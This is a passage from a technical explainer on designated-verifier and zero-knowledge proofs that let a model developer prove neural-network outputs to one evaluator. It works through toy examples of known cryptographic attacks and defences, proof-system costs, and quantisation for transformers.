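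### The missing input

That argument assumes s is the same in both runs. The 1996 hash covers c, G and M but not s, so a dishonest developer can choose s last. Guilin Wang found this attack, and Kamm sets out the steps.

In the toy example, the developer keeps w = 2, r = 7 and t = 6, so c = 3 and G = 18 as before. But it computes M with the exponent 1 instead of t, which gives M = 9¹ = 9. The hash is now 3 + 18 + 9 = 30, or 8 modulo 11, and the response is d = 6 + 3·(8 + 2) = 36, or 3 modulo 11. The first check passes because 18 · 8¹⁰ and 2³ are both 8. The second check requires 9 · s¹⁰ = 9³ = 16, which the developer solves to get s = 2. The evaluator accepts 2 as the signature, although the real one is 16.

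The developer can then exploit the evaluator's ability to forge proofs. Undeniable signatures come with a disavowal protocol that lets a signer prove that a number is *not* its signature. *Designated Verifier Signature Schemes* (Lipmaa, Wang and Bao, 2005) showed that the signer can abuse this protocol. In a later dispute, the developer truthfully proves that 2 is not its signature on 9, and a third party concludes that the evaluator forged the proof.

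One repair is to hash s and both public keys along with the other values, which forces the developer to choose s before it learns h. The developer could instead prove that G and M have the same exponent, but Kamm notes that this makes the signature longer. Likewise, the hash in a single-message proof about a neural network has to cover the evaluator's public key as well as C, x and y.

Lipmaa and colleagues also introduced non-delegatability, the requirement that anyone who can produce a valid signature must know the signer's or the verifier's secret key. They showed that several earlier schemes fail this requirement. In a scheme that fails it, a key holder could let someone else make signatures without handing over the key.

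Kudla and Paterson (2005) observed in *Non-interactive Designated Verifier Proofs and Undeniable Signatures* that designated-verifier proofs were widely used but still appeared to have no formal security model.

### Several evaluators at once

A developer may want to convince two evaluators with one proof. Jakobsson and colleagues do this by multiplying the evaluators' public keys and using the product in place of yB. If the secret keys are 4 and 5, the public keys are 16 and 9, and their product modulo 23 is 6. The secret key for 6 is 4 + 5 = 9, which neither evaluator knows. Each evaluator believes the claim because it knows that its own secret key did not go into a forgery. An outsider can't rule out that the two forged the proof together, which they could do without showing each other their secret keys.

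This makes it more important to check that each evaluator knows its own secret key. Suppose the second evaluator sees the first one's public key, 16, and then publishes 3 as its own. The product is 16 · 3 = 2, and the secret behind 2 is 1. The second evaluator now knows the whole joint secret and can forge proofs that convince the first. It could not have proved that it knew the secret behind 3 without working out the first evaluator's secret key.

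### An OR gate for any zk-SNARK

The 1996 protocol proves that two numbers are powers with the same secret exponent. The claim that a neural network produced a certain answer does not have that form, so Li and Zhang put the "or" into the computation that the zk-SNARK proves.

A zk-SNARK typically proves that the prover knows secret inputs that satisfy a circuit, a computation written as additions and multiplications. Li and Zhang join two circuits, one for the claim and one that derives a public key from a secret key.

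1. The claim's circuit runs on the secret inputs. If its outputs match the expected ones, a = 1; otherwise a = 0.
2. The key circuit runs on the secret inputs. If its output matches the evaluator's public key, b = 1; otherwise b = 0.
3. A final constraint requires a + b − ab = 1, which holds if at least one of a and b is 1.

A circuit of additions and multiplications can't directly test whether two numbers match, so the prover supplies an extra value v. Let x be the difference between the two numbers. The circuit sets z = 1 − xv and requires xz = 0. If x = 0, then z = 1 whatever v is. If x is not 0, then z must be 0, so the prover has to supply v = 1/x. The prover therefore can't get z = 1 when the numbers differ.

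The developer makes a proof using its weights, and the evaluator can make one using its key. The zk-SNARK does not change, and anyone can still check the proof. Zero knowledge makes the developer's proof non-transferable because nobody can distinguish either proof from the simulator's output, so nobody can distinguish the two proofs from each other. In Li and Zhang's code, the evaluator's public key is an input to the circuit, so the developer can use one circuit for different evaluators.

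The choice of key check affects soundness. Li and Zhang stress that their construction also works with zk-SNARKs designed to resist quantum computers, and they test one called Aurora. But the key check in their tests uses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break. A prover with such a machine could calculate the evaluator's secret key and then prove false claims, however strong the zk-SNARK. Resisting quantum attacks therefore requires a different kind of key.

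### What the key check costs

Deriving an ECDSA public key takes about 95,000 constraints. The equivalent circuits for RSA and Ed25519, two other common schemes, need more than 500,000. Li and Zhang added the ECDSA check to general-purpose claims of five sizes and measured proving times on a 16-core virtual machine. They used Aurora and Groth16, a popular zk-SNARK with very short proofs.

| Constraints in the claim | Groth16, without and with the key check | Aurora, without and with the key check |
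|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 2.45 s, 6.56 s (+167.6%) | 26.80 s, 111.85 s (+317.4%) |
| 2¹⁷ (131,072) | 3.63 s, 7.16 s (+97.1%) | 55.50 s, 112.10 s (+102.0%) |
| 2¹⁸ (262,144) | 5.90 s, 9.39 s (+59.2%) | 112.42 s, 233.08 s (+107.3%) |
| 2¹⁹ (524,288) | 11.76 s, 15.24 s (+29.6%) | 236.52 s, 482.78 s (+104.1%) |
| 2²⁰ (1,048,576) | 22.85 s, 24.86 s (+8.8%) | 551.56 s, 1,003.36 s (+81.9%) |

With Groth16, the key check adds two to four seconds to the proving time, whatever the size of the claim. That more than doubles the time for the smallest claim but adds less than a tenth for the largest. The proof stays the same size, and checking it takes almost exactly as long as before.

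Aurora behaves differently because it pads every circuit to a power of two. The smallest claim and the key check together come to about 160,000 constraints, which Aurora pads to 262,144, four times the size of the claim alone. Each larger claim moves up one power of two, which roughly doubles its proving and checking times.

These are the worst cases for Aurora because the number of constraints in every tested claim was already an exact power of two. A claim with 900,000 constraints would have room for the key check before the next power of two, 1,048,576, so by Li and Zhang's account the check would add no overhead.

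They leave a more efficient key check to future work. For example, the evaluator could choose a random secret and register its hash as a public key, so that the circuit has to compute only one hash. Some hash functions are designed to need few constraints. But the evaluator would have to register a new key instead of using one that is already certified.

### Adding the "or" to a neural-network proof

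Li and Zhang did not test their construction on a neural network, so its cost there has to be inferred. Because the key check has a fixed size, its share of the total cost should shrink as the claim grows. Its 95,000 constraints would add about 0.01% to a claim with a billion. In a system that pads to powers of two, the check could still double the proving time, but only if it pushed the total past a power of two. That would happen for fewer than one in 5,000 claim sizes between 2²⁹ and 2³⁰.

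The evaluator's side of the construction takes more computation. To forge a proof in Li and Zhang's design, the evaluator enters its key as the secret input, but it must still run the claim's circuit, even though the output will be wrong, and then prove the whole joined circuit. For a large language model, a forgery would take about as much computation as a genuine proof. An evaluator with one server could not have made such a proof in a reasonable time, and a competitor who knew this would have good reason to believe that the developer made it. The formal definition does not address this problem, because it requires only that the verifier could make the proof in principle.

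Sharing inputs between the two circuits can also prevent the evaluator from forging a proof. In Li and Zhang's code, the evaluator's key goes into the same inputs of the claim's circuit that the developer would use for its own data. If a neural network's circuit requires every weight to be a small whole number, the 64-bit pieces of the key would break that rule and the forged proof would fail. Giving the key its own inputs would avoid this, because the evaluator could then set the weights to zero.

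Specialised provers pose a harder problem because they may have no single circuit to which a developer could add an OR gate. *zkComposer* (2026) describes a prover for neural networks that splits the computation into parts, proves each part separately and links the proofs through commitments. Each part's proof uses GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer. GKR suits a network's regular structure much better than the irregular arithmetic of a key check.

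The commitments are also an obstacle. If the prover has to show, outside the circuit, that it used the weights committed to in C, an evaluator that doesn't know those weights will fail at that step, even if the circuit contains an OR gate. The "or" would have to cover the link to the commitment as well.

One possible route is to keep the key check out of the circuit. Zhu, Zhang and Song present CompGroth16, a version of Groth16 that can be combined with protocols like Schnorr's using "and" or "or". The usual way to join two Schnorr proofs by "or" is to let the prover fake one. For example, a developer who knows the secret 7 behind the public value 13, but not the evaluator's secret 4 behind 16, would fake the proof for 16.

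1. For the evaluator's half, the developer works backwards, as in the faked Schnorr transcript. It chooses the challenge 5 and the response 3, and computes the opening message that fits, which is 9.
2. For its own half, it picks k = 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16, as an honest prover would.
3. A challenge arrives for both halves together, say 8. The two separate challenges must add up to it, so the developer's own half gets 8 − 5 = 3.
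4. The developer answers 3 honestly, with 3·7 + 4 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.

Both halves pass, since 13³ · 16 and 16⁵ · 9 are each equal to 2³ = 8. The developer was free to choose one challenge but not both, so it had to know at least one secret. The evaluator could do the same with the roles reversed, and the two records would look alike. A key check of this kind takes a few exponentiations instead of 95,000 constraints. *RETRACT ENTRUST*, a design for designated-verifier credentials, is similarly modular. It uses a commitment to link a proof about a signed credential to a zk-SNARK. Neither design is for neural networks, and a specialised prover would need its own version of the technique.

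The more general option is to wrap one proof in another. The developer first makes an ordinary proof that y = f(W, x), using whatever prover suits the model, and keeps it private. It then proves to the evaluator that it either has a proof that passes the ordinary check or knows the evaluator's secret key. In this second proof, the circuit for the claim is just the first proof's checking algorithm, so Li and Zhang's OR gate applies directly. The evaluator can forge the second proof without running the model or proving anything about it, which also answers the objection that the evaluator lacked the hardware to forge a proof.

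How much computation wrapping adds depends on how easily the first proof can be checked. Groth16's check is fast at every size Li and Zhang tested, so its circuit should stay small. Aurora's checking time grows in proportion to the number of constraints in the claim, reaching 9.3 seconds at 2²⁰ constraints, so a circuit for checking an Aurora proof would grow with the model and wrapping would save little. The checking algorithm also has to be rewritten to output "accept" or "reject" as a number, because a circuit that fails on a bad proof would stop the evaluator from using its key.

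Wrapping also leaves the developer with a publicly verifiable first proof, which it can delete once the second one is finished.

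## Proofs that can be checked only with a secret key

Anyone can check a proof made with Li and Zhang's OR gate, but only the evaluator has reason to believe it. In other designated-verifier systems, checking a proof requires the evaluator's secret key. The key contains test questions that the developer can't see, and the developer's answers are meaningless to anyone who doesn't know those questions. Some of these systems have very short proofs, and others have very fast provers.

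### A test the developer must not see

*Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments via Linear Interactive Proofs* (Bitansky, Chiesa and colleagues, 2022) describes in full the standard method for making short proofs, which first appeared at a conference in 2013. The method starts from a linear probabilistically checkable proof, or linear PCP. The developer writes a long list of numbers, called the proof vector. The evaluator asks for a few weighted sums of its entries instead of reading the list. Each set of weights is a query.

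In a toy example with all arithmetic modulo 101, the developer claims to know two numbers whose sum is 12 and whose product is 35. Its secret numbers are 5 and 7. The proof vector lists both numbers, then the square of the first, their product, and the square of the second: (5, 7, 25, 35, 49). The evaluator picks the random numbers 3 and 2 for its first two queries, and 4 and 9 for its third.

| Query | Weights | Answer | Check |
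|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 29 | |
| Second | (0, 0, 9, 12, 4) | 33 | 29² = 33 |
| Third | (9, 9, 0, 4, 0) | 46 | 4·35 + 9·12 = 46 |

The second query tests whether the last three entries are the squares and product of the first two. Its weights are 3², 2·3·2 and 2², so an honest prover's second answer is the square of its first. The third query tests the claim, with weight 4 on the product and 9 on the sum.

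Suppose a developer that doesn't know 5 and 7 tries 6 and 6, which have the right sum but the wrong product. It writes 35 instead of 36 for their product, which gives (6, 6, 36, 35, 36). The third check passes. The second check fails because the first answer is 30, whose square is 92, but the second answer is 80. If the evaluator's first two random numbers are r₁ and r₂, the mismatch is always 2r₁r₂. The false proof therefore passes only if r₁ or r₂ is zero, which happens for about 2% of pairs modulo 101 and for a negligible share in a field of realistic size.

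A developer that saw the queries first could get around this by changing the third entry from 36 to 71, because (6, 6, 71, 35, 36) passes every check. Soundness therefore depends on keeping the queries secret until the developer can no longer change its proof vector.

In a real proof, the vector covers every intermediate value of the computation. In the simplest version, it has s + s² entries for a circuit with s gates, or about a trillion for a million gates. Bitansky and colleagues also give a version whose vector grows only in proportion to s. It uses quadratic span programs, a compact way of writing a circuit as polynomials.

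### Encrypting the queries

The evaluator can hide its queries and still get answers if it encrypts the weights with a scheme that allows addition. Anyone who has encryptions of 3 and 2 can compute an encryption of their sum without learning either number. Adding five copies of the encryption of 3 to seven copies of the encryption of 2 gives an encryption of 5·3 + 7·2 = 29, the answer to the first query.

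1. In the setup, the evaluator or someone it trusts picks the queries, encrypts every weight and publishes the ciphertexts. The evaluator keeps the decryption key and the random numbers it needs for the checks.
2. The developer computes the proof vector from its secret data and uses the entries to combine the ciphertexts. This produces one new ciphertext for each query.
3. The evaluator decrypts the new ciphertexts and runs the checks.

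The developer could still use different proof vectors for different queries, so the evaluator adds a fourth query that is a secret random combination of the other three. With the multipliers 2, 5 and 3, its weights are (33, 31, 45, 72, 20), and an honest developer would answer 58. The evaluator checks that 2·29 + 5·33 + 3·46 also comes to 58. The proof is four ciphertexts, whatever the size of the computation.

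The queries depend on the circuit but not on the particular claim, so one setup works for every prompt as long as the model's architecture stays the same. Checking time grows with the public inputs and not with the model, but there are at least as many published ciphertexts as gates in the circuit.

The answers as described leak information, because 29 = 3·5 + 2·7 is an equation about the developer's secrets. The developer can prevent this by adding to its list of secrets a fresh random number that appears in no equation of the claim. The first answer is then random, the second is its square, the third is a value the evaluator could have computed alone, and the fourth follows from the others. The developer also rerandomises the ciphertexts to hide how it combined them.

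The same method gives publicly verifiable proofs if the setup replaces the encryption with an encoding that anyone can test without decoding. Known encodings of this kind rely on pairings, an operation on certain elliptic curves, and allow only quadratic tests. An evaluator with a secret key can decrypt the answers and run any test on them, which allows a wider choice of encryption schemes, including some that may resist quantum computers.

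### Why the encryption must allow addition and nothing else

Hiding the queries isn't enough to prevent cheating. Fully homomorphic encryption would hide them, but it lets anyone run any calculation on the encrypted values. A cheating developer could use it to compute the correction from 36 to 71 inside the encryption and produce encryptions of four passing answers without learning the queries.

The scheme therefore has to be *linear-only*. Given encryptions of a₁, …, aₘ, the only way to produce a valid new ciphertext must be to choose numbers β, α₁, …, αₘ and compute an encryption of

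β + α₁a₁ + … + αₘaₘ.

The formal definition requires an extractor that can recover these numbers from any efficient algorithm that outputs a valid ciphertext. A cheating developer can then give only the kind of answers that the linear PCP was designed to catch.

Cryptographers assume, but cannot prove, that certain schemes have this property. The Paillier scheme, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, does not have it in its ordinary form, because it is easy to pick a valid ciphertext at random without knowing what it contains. Bitansky and colleagues suggest encrypting each number a twice, once as a and once as α·a, where α is secret. Two ciphertexts picked at random will almost never have this relation, so the evaluator can reject them. This doubles the proof from four ciphertexts to eight.

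Without the repair, they can prove soundness only for claims that the developer fixes before seeing the setup. They know of no attack on claims chosen later, but the gap matters in the running example because the evaluator chooses its prompts long after the setup.

Strong assumptions of this sort are hard to avoid. As Bitansky and colleagues note, Gentry and Wichs showed that the usual black-box methods cannot be used to prove a succinct non-interactive argument for general claims secure under a falsifiable assumption. A falsifiable assumption is one that a simple test could show to be wrong.

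### Shorter proofs from lattices

A large quantum computer could break Paillier encryption and the pairing-based encodings. The leading alternative is lattice-based encryption, which hides a message in linear equations with small random errors. Bitansky and colleagues were wary of this option because slight changes turn some lattice schemes into fully homomorphic ones, which makes it less certain that the originals allow only addition.

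*Lattice-Based SNARGs and Their Application to More Efficient Obfuscation* (2017), by Boneh, Ishai and colleagues, introduced linear-only vector encryption, which puts several numbers into one ciphertext. In the toy example, the first ciphertext would hold the first weight of each query, (3, 0, 9), and the second would hold the second weights, (2, 0, 9). The developer combines the five ciphertexts using 5, 7, 25, 35 and 49, and gets one ciphertext holding all three answers, (29, 33, 46). This forces the developer to use the same proof vector for every query, so the evaluator no longer needs the fourth query. Boneh and colleagues conjectured that variants of Regev encryption, a standard lattice scheme, have the linear-only property. In 2018 the same group published a lattice construction whose prover is nearly as efficient as possible, according to Li and Zhang.

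These papers mainly studied how resource use grows. Gennaro and colleagues published a more practical lattice scheme in 2018, and Ishai, Su and Wu greatly improved on it in *Shorter and Faster Post-Quantum Designated-Verifier zkSNARKs from Lattices* (2021). For a general claim with 2²⁰ (about a million) constraints, their proof is just over 16 kilobytes. They compare it with earlier systems as follows.

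| Compared with | Proof length | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lattice designated-verifier zk-SNARKs | 42 times shorter | 60 times faster | |
| Earlier post-quantum zk-SNARKs for general claims | 10.3 times shorter | | |
| Groth16 | 131 times longer | 1.2 times faster | 2.8 times faster |

Su's master's thesis on the same work, *Shorter and Faster Post-Quantum Designated-Verifier zkSNARK from Lattices*, reports 68 seconds to make the proof and 1.2 milliseconds to check it. By these ratios, the older lattice prover would have needed more than an hour, and its proofs were over 600 kilobytes long. Li and Zhang's 23 seconds for Groth16 at the same size came from different software and a different machine, so that figure doesn't contradict Ishai and colleagues' claim to be slightly faster.

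*LUNA* (Steinfeld, Sakzad and colleagues, 2022) reduced lattice proofs to under 6 kilobytes. All these figures are for general-purpose circuits. A proof for a neural network should be about as short, because the number of ciphertexts in a proof does not depend on the circuit, but setup and proving time would grow with the size of the model.

The security of these systems is now in doubt. Ahmadi, Eghlidos and colleagues (2025) divide the existing lattice constructions into those that assume linear-only encryption and those that assume linear targeted malleability, a weaker requirement with a simulator in place of the extractor. They describe the first assumption as "cryptanalytically broken" and the second as non-standard and less established. Ishai and colleagues rely on linear-only vector encryption, so if this assessment is right, there is no longer a sound argument that their proofs resist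 quantum attack. This does not in itself give an attacker a way to produce false proofs, but a developer choosing a system could not treat 16 kilobytes as the size of a secure post-quantum proof.

Designated-verifier proofs can be far shorter if quantum attacks are not a concern. Bitansky and colleagues describe one that consists of a single Paillier ciphertext. It takes 256 bytes with the 1,024-bit key they consider, though keys of that length are now too short for new systems. In 2025, Arnon, Dujmovic and Ishai showed that a proof can consist of one group element and a short string of extra bits, compared with three group elements for Groth16.

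### What a rejection gives away

The setup takes so much computation that an evaluator would want to use it many times. Reusing it can be dangerous, because the developer may learn something about the hidden queries from each verdict.

The attack is easiest to see with a traditional PCP, where the verifier reads a few positions of a long proof. Suppose a proof has ten positions and the evaluator's fixed, secret test reads positions 2, 5 and 9. The developer takes a valid proof of some true claim, changes position 1 and submits it. The evaluator accepts. The developer restores position 1 and changes position 2, and the evaluator rejects. After ten such submissions, the developer knows which positions the evaluator reads. It can then write a proof of a false claim that passes the test because those three positions look right, even if the rest is nonsense.

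Encrypting the test doesn't help, since the developer learns its queries from the verdicts without decrypting anything. Bitansky and colleagues call this the *verifier rejection problem*. Soundness fails once the developer knows the queries, even if it doesn't have the decryption key. In a lattice scheme, the key may be exposed as well. Ciphertexts with too much noise decrypt wrongly, so a developer could add noise deliberately and learn about the key from the rejections.

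One defence is to make a new setup for every proof. This is practical for the systems built on traditional PCPs in which the setup is tiny, but much less so for the systems described here, whose setup grows with the circuit. An evaluator that challenged 44 answers would need 44 setups, each at least as large as the computation it tests.

The evaluator could instead keep its verdicts secret. For example, it might collect all 44 proofs, check them together, announce the results and then retire the key. But verdicts are hard to hide for long if a failed check has consequences. The evaluator could also retire the key at the first rejection, which would not affect an honest developer because its proofs always pass. A dishonest developer can still learn from acceptances, since every altered proof that passes reveals a position the test skips.

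A better defence is a test whose verdicts the developer can predict. In the toy linear PCP, the evaluator's queries put random weights on every entry of the proof vector, so the evaluator rejects almost any altered proof. The developer knows this beforehand, so they learn nothing from seeing a rejection.

A given proof vector passes the evaluator's checks either always or almost never. Bitansky and colleagues call this general property *strong knowledge*, and the lecture slides *Zero-Knowledge and/or Succinct Proofs or Arguments* call it reusable soundness. Once the developer has fixed the proof vector, each check tests whether a polynomial in the evaluator's random numbers is zero. If the queries have degree d₁ in those numbers and the check has degree d₂ in the answers, the polynomial has degree at most d₁d₂. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero for at most a fraction d₁d₂/|F|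 of the possible choices, where |F| is the size of the field. For the simplest version, both degrees are 2 and the bound is 4/|F|, which is about 4% modulo 101 and negligible in a large field.

Traditional PCPs can't have this property for hard problems. Suppose one did, so that every proof passed either always or at most 1/3 of the time. Take a valid proof and overwrite, one by one, the positions that the verifier reads less than half the time. Each change lowers the chance of acceptance by at most 1/2, which is too little to take it from 1 to 1/3, so the chance stays at 1 even after all these positions are overwritten. The few positions that remain would then be enough to convince a verifier, but hard problems don't have such short evidence.

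The single-ciphertext proof is short because it uses a traditional PCP, but this also means that an evaluator must not both reuse the setup and reveal its verdicts. The proofs with four or eight ciphertexts come from linear PCPs and have strong knowledge, but the formal argument for reusing their setup still needs a stronger version of the linear-only assumption. The extractor has to keep working as the developer sends new ciphertexts, and it must recognise invalid ones, because otherwise a rejection might tell the developer something new.

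### If the key leaks

Li and Zhang designed their OR gate partly because they believe Bitansky and colleagues' construction has the same weakness as an encrypted public proof. They argue that an outsider who obtains the evaluator's secret key can check every earlier proof and conclude that only the developer could have made it.

This reasoning is incomplete for the encrypted-query construction, because the definition of soundness covers only provers who see nothing beyond the published ciphertexts. The evaluator also holds the decryption key and the random numbers used in the checks, so the definition does not rule out the evaluator forging a proof.

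In fact, forging one is easy. Take a false claim: the developer knows two numbers modulo 101 whose sum is 13 and whose product is 35. No such numbers exist. The evaluator makes up four answers that its own checks will accept:

1. It picks a random first answer, say 50.
2. It squares this to get the second answer, 76.
3. It computes the value that the third check expects, 4·35 + 9·13 = 55.
4. It combines these with its secret multipliers, 2·50 + 5·76 + 3·55, to get the fourth answer, 39.

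It then encrypts 50, 76, 55 and 39 with the public key. The result passes every check.

For a scheme to be non-transferable, a forged proof of a true claim must also look like a genuine one, even to an outsider who has the key and can read the answers. The zero-knowledge version of the toy scheme meets this requirement. The developer's extra random number makes the first answer random in a genuine proof, as it is in a forged one, and in both cases the other three answers follow from the first. Rerandomising removes any difference between the developer's combined ciphertexts and the evaluator's fresh ones.

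The simulator that Bitansky and colleagues use to prove zero knowledge for general circuits works the same way. It takes the evaluator's honestly generated secret numbers, picks random values for most of the answers and computes the rest so that the checks pass. They use it to argue for zero knowledge, not non-transferability, but the evaluator has everything the simulator needs and can therefore run it.

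Li and Zhang's criticism therefore doesn't hold for the zero-knowledge version of this construction, which seems to meet their definition of a strong designated verifier. Forging a proof also takes the evaluator much less computation than with the OR gate, since it requires a few encryptions and no run of the model.

If the developer leaves out the random number or the rerandomising, a key holder may be able to recognise a genuine proof. Lattice ciphertexts make this harder to avoid because their noise grows with each addition. A combined ciphertext can therefore look different from a fresh one unless the developer adds enough noise to hide the difference. As before, the evaluator must also actually have had the key.

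As with the OR gate, a leak of the secret key mainly harms the evaluator, which can't trust any proof that arrives after the leak. If the evaluator says it received a proof before the leak, only its own records support that claim.

### Faster proofs from secret tags

The second family of systems gives up short proofs for speed. The evaluator holds a secret number Δ, and each value x in the developer's computation has a tag

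M = K + xΔ.

The developer knows x and M, and the evaluator knows K and Δ. K is different for each value, while Δ stays the same. The tag M commits the developer to x, because the developer can't compute the new tag that a different x would require.

Let Δ = 37 and K = 12, again modulo 101. The tag for x = 5 is 12 + 5·37 = 197, which reduces to 96. If the developer later claims that x was 6, it needs the tag 12 + 6·37 = 234, which reduces to 32. Subtracting the first tag from the second gives 32 − 96 = −64, which reduces to 37, the value of Δ. A developer that could find the second tag could therefore calculate the evaluator's secret Δ. Its chance of guessing Δ is one in 101 here and negligible in a large field.

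The parties get these numbers from a protocol called vector oblivious linear evaluation, or VOLE. It gives the developer random values with their tags and gives the evaluator the matching keys, without either side learning the other's numbers. Suppose the developer receives the random value 20 with the tag 96, and the evaluator receives K = 63. To commit to 5, the developer sends the difference 5 − 20, which is 86 modulo 101. The evaluator changes its key to 63 − 86·37, which is 12 modulo 101. The evaluator learns nothing about the 5 from the number 86, because it doesn't know that the random value was 20.

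The prover and verifier can add values without exchanging messages. If two values have tags M₁ and M₂ and keys K₁ and K₂, their sum has the tag M₁ + M₂ and the key K₁ + K₂. Multiplying by a public constant works the same way. Multiplying two secret values is harder, because the product of their tags has a term in Δ².

### Checking a product

Suppose the developer has committed to x = 5, y = 7 and z = 35, and wants to show that z = xy.

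| Value | Developer's tag M | Evaluator's key K |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 96 | 12 |
| y = 7 | 77 | 20 |
| z = 35 | 42 | 60 |

The evaluator computes B = KₓKᵧ + K_zΔ from its own numbers and gets 12·20 + 60·37, which is 36. Replacing each key by M minus the value times Δ turns this into

B = MₓMᵧ − (xMᵧ + yMₓ − M_z)Δ + (xy − z)Δ².

If z is xy, the last term disappears. The developer knows every remaining value on the right except Δ, so it can compute the two coefficients. The first is 96·77, which is 19, and the second is 5·77 + 7·96 − 42, which is 5. The evaluator confirms that 19 − 5·37 is 36.

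If z is not xy, the term in Δ² remains, so the equation is quadratic in Δ and holds for at most two of the 101 possible values, whatever two numbers the developer sends. Because the developer doesn't know Δ, a false product passes with probability at most 2/101, or 2/|F| in general.

Sending 19 and 5 openly would leak information about x, y and z, so the developer hides them with one more tagged random value, say 30, whose tag is 39 and key is 40. It sends 19 + 39 = 58 and 5 + 30 = 35. The evaluator adds the key 40 to B to get 76, and checks that 58 − 35·37 is also 76.

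The two parties can check a million products at once. After the developer commits to all its values, the evaluator sends random weights, and the developer uses them to compute one weighted sum of the first coefficients and another of the second coefficients. One random value hides both sums, so the developer sends only two numbers for the whole batch. Finally, the developer reveals the tag of the output, which the evaluator compares with the key.

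Reusing Δ is safe in a large field for much the same reason as with linear PCPs. Each time the evaluator rejects a false product, the developer can rule out at most two candidates for Δ. The developer could find Δ = 37 after about 50 rejections modulo 101, but a field with 2¹²⁸ elements has too many candidates to eliminate this way.

### Who could have made the transcript

A record of such a session doesn't convince an outsider, even one who receives Δ and all the keys, because the evaluator can invent the developer's messages. It can do this even if the claim is false, and without knowing any of the developer's secret values. For the commitments, it writes down random differences, which are all it would see in a real session. For the product check, it picks the second number at random, say 50, and calculates the first as 76 + 50·37, which is 7. The pair (7, 50) passes the check just as (58,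 35) did. For the final step, it uses its own key to compute the tag of any output it likes.

The hidden co-verifier problem returns, however, if a competitor chooses Δ and plays the evaluator's role in the VOLE protocol while the evaluator only relays messages. The developer therefore has to make sure that the evaluator itself holds the secret. With Li and Zhang's single-message proofs, the developer can check this once, when the evaluator registers its key.

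### Speed in exchange for length

Basic VOLE proofs are not succinct. The developer sends one number for every multiplication, and the evaluator updates a key for each one. At eight bytes per number, one proof of a computation with a billion multiplications requires eight gigabytes of messages. The evaluator also does about as much arithmetic as the computation itself, so it needs hardware on a similar scale to the developer's.

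In return, the developer only has to compute a few extra products for each multiplication, and can process the circuit in order. *Feta* (Baum, Jadoul and colleagues, 2022) explains that practical succinct provers have an overhead that grows with the size of the claim, and that they jump around in memory, which slows them further on larger claims. The paper estimates that two VOLE-based systems, Mac'n'Cheese and QuickSilver, handle about seven million AND gates (each of which multiplies two bits) a second on a single processor thread. At that rate, proving knowledge of an input to SHA-256, a standard hash function with about 22,600 AND gates, takes about three milliseconds.

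By comparison, Su's 68 seconds for 2²⁰ constraints is about 15,000 constraints a second. One constraint on large numbers can replace many AND gates, so the true gap in speed is smaller than the gap between these figures. For neural networks, the comparison depends on how many multiplications the model needs and how the developer encodes them.

The evaluator must also be known before the developer makes the proof, because the two have to share tags and keys first. Baum and colleagues relax this requirement by replacing the single evaluator who holds Δ with n evaluators, each holding a share of every random value that the developer will use. The shares are points on a random polynomial of degree t, so t evaluators together learn nothing about the value. The developer broadcasts the differences between its real values and the random ones, and the evaluators recompute the circuit on their shares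 and compare results. An outsider who trusts that no more than t of the evaluators are dishonest can accept the group's verdict. This makes the proof more useful for convincing others, which a developer with a sensitive result does not want.

In the faster of their two protocols, t must be less than a quarter of n. After a separate preparation step, the SHA-256 proof with five evaluators took about seven milliseconds to make and under 15 milliseconds to check. A circuit with a million AND gates took 96 milliseconds to prepare, 30 to prove and 90 to check. With 100 evaluators, those steps took 431, 176 and 219 milliseconds for the same circuit.

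The threshold protects the developer's secrets as well as the verdict. With five evaluators, t is 1, so any two evaluators could pool their shares to recover the random values, subtract those from what the developer broadcast, and obtain the model's weights.

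## Turning a neural network or an agent's run into a provable statement

The proof systems described so far work on additions and multiplications of whole numbers. A language model also needs fractions, exponentials and square roots, so the developer has to rewrite y = f(W, x) before proving it. Most of the systems below make publicly verifiable proofs, but the rewriting doesn't depend on who checks the proof. A developer could therefore use the same rewriting with any designated-verifier system that accepts the same kinds of constraint.

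Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of nearly identical layers. The text enters as a matrix with one row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer changes the rows in four stages.

| Stage | What it does | How the developer proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Rescales each row to a standard size | Range checks on a square root and a division |
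| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies the rows by three weight matrices | Random check or sumcheck |
| Attention | Scores each token against earlier ones, turns the scores into shares (softmax), and averages the values by those shares | Sumcheck for the products, a lookup table for the exponentials, range checks for the divisions |
| Feed-forward network | Multiplies by a weight matrix, applies an activation function, multiplies by another | Sumcheck, and a lookup table or polynomial for the activation function |

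### Integers in place of fractions

Quantisation replaces each number with an integer and a scale. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an integer q to stand for the number S·q, where a whole layer or matrix usually shares the scale S. (The full version adds a fixed offset.) With S = 0.01, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an intermediate value of 1.20 becomes 120. The developer divides their product, 4,440, by 100 to return to the same scale, because the integers would otherwise grow with every multiplication. Rounding gives 44, which stands for 0.44, while the exact product is 0.444.

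The proof system does its arithmetic modulo a prime p, so an equation that is false for ordinary integers can still pass. Modulo 101, for example, 10 · 12 = 19, and a developer could cheat by presenting 19 as the product. zkGPT avoids this by using a prime so large that no intermediate value comes near it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime just under 2³¹, because numbers of that size fit in a single machine word and make the prover faster. But a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹, so *Sable* has to supply bounds for every equation in the model, showing that neither side can reach p.

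### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Matrix products make up most of a transformer's arithmetic. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and a proof with one constraint for each would be enormous. A random check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes far fewer. Suppose the prover claims that AB = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

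(This C is a matrix, not the model commitment.) The verifier picks a random vector, r = (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr.

1. Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23).
2. A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
3. Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

If the prover had changed the 50 in C to 51, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. The check needs three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications, instead of the 69 billion in standard matrix multiplication.

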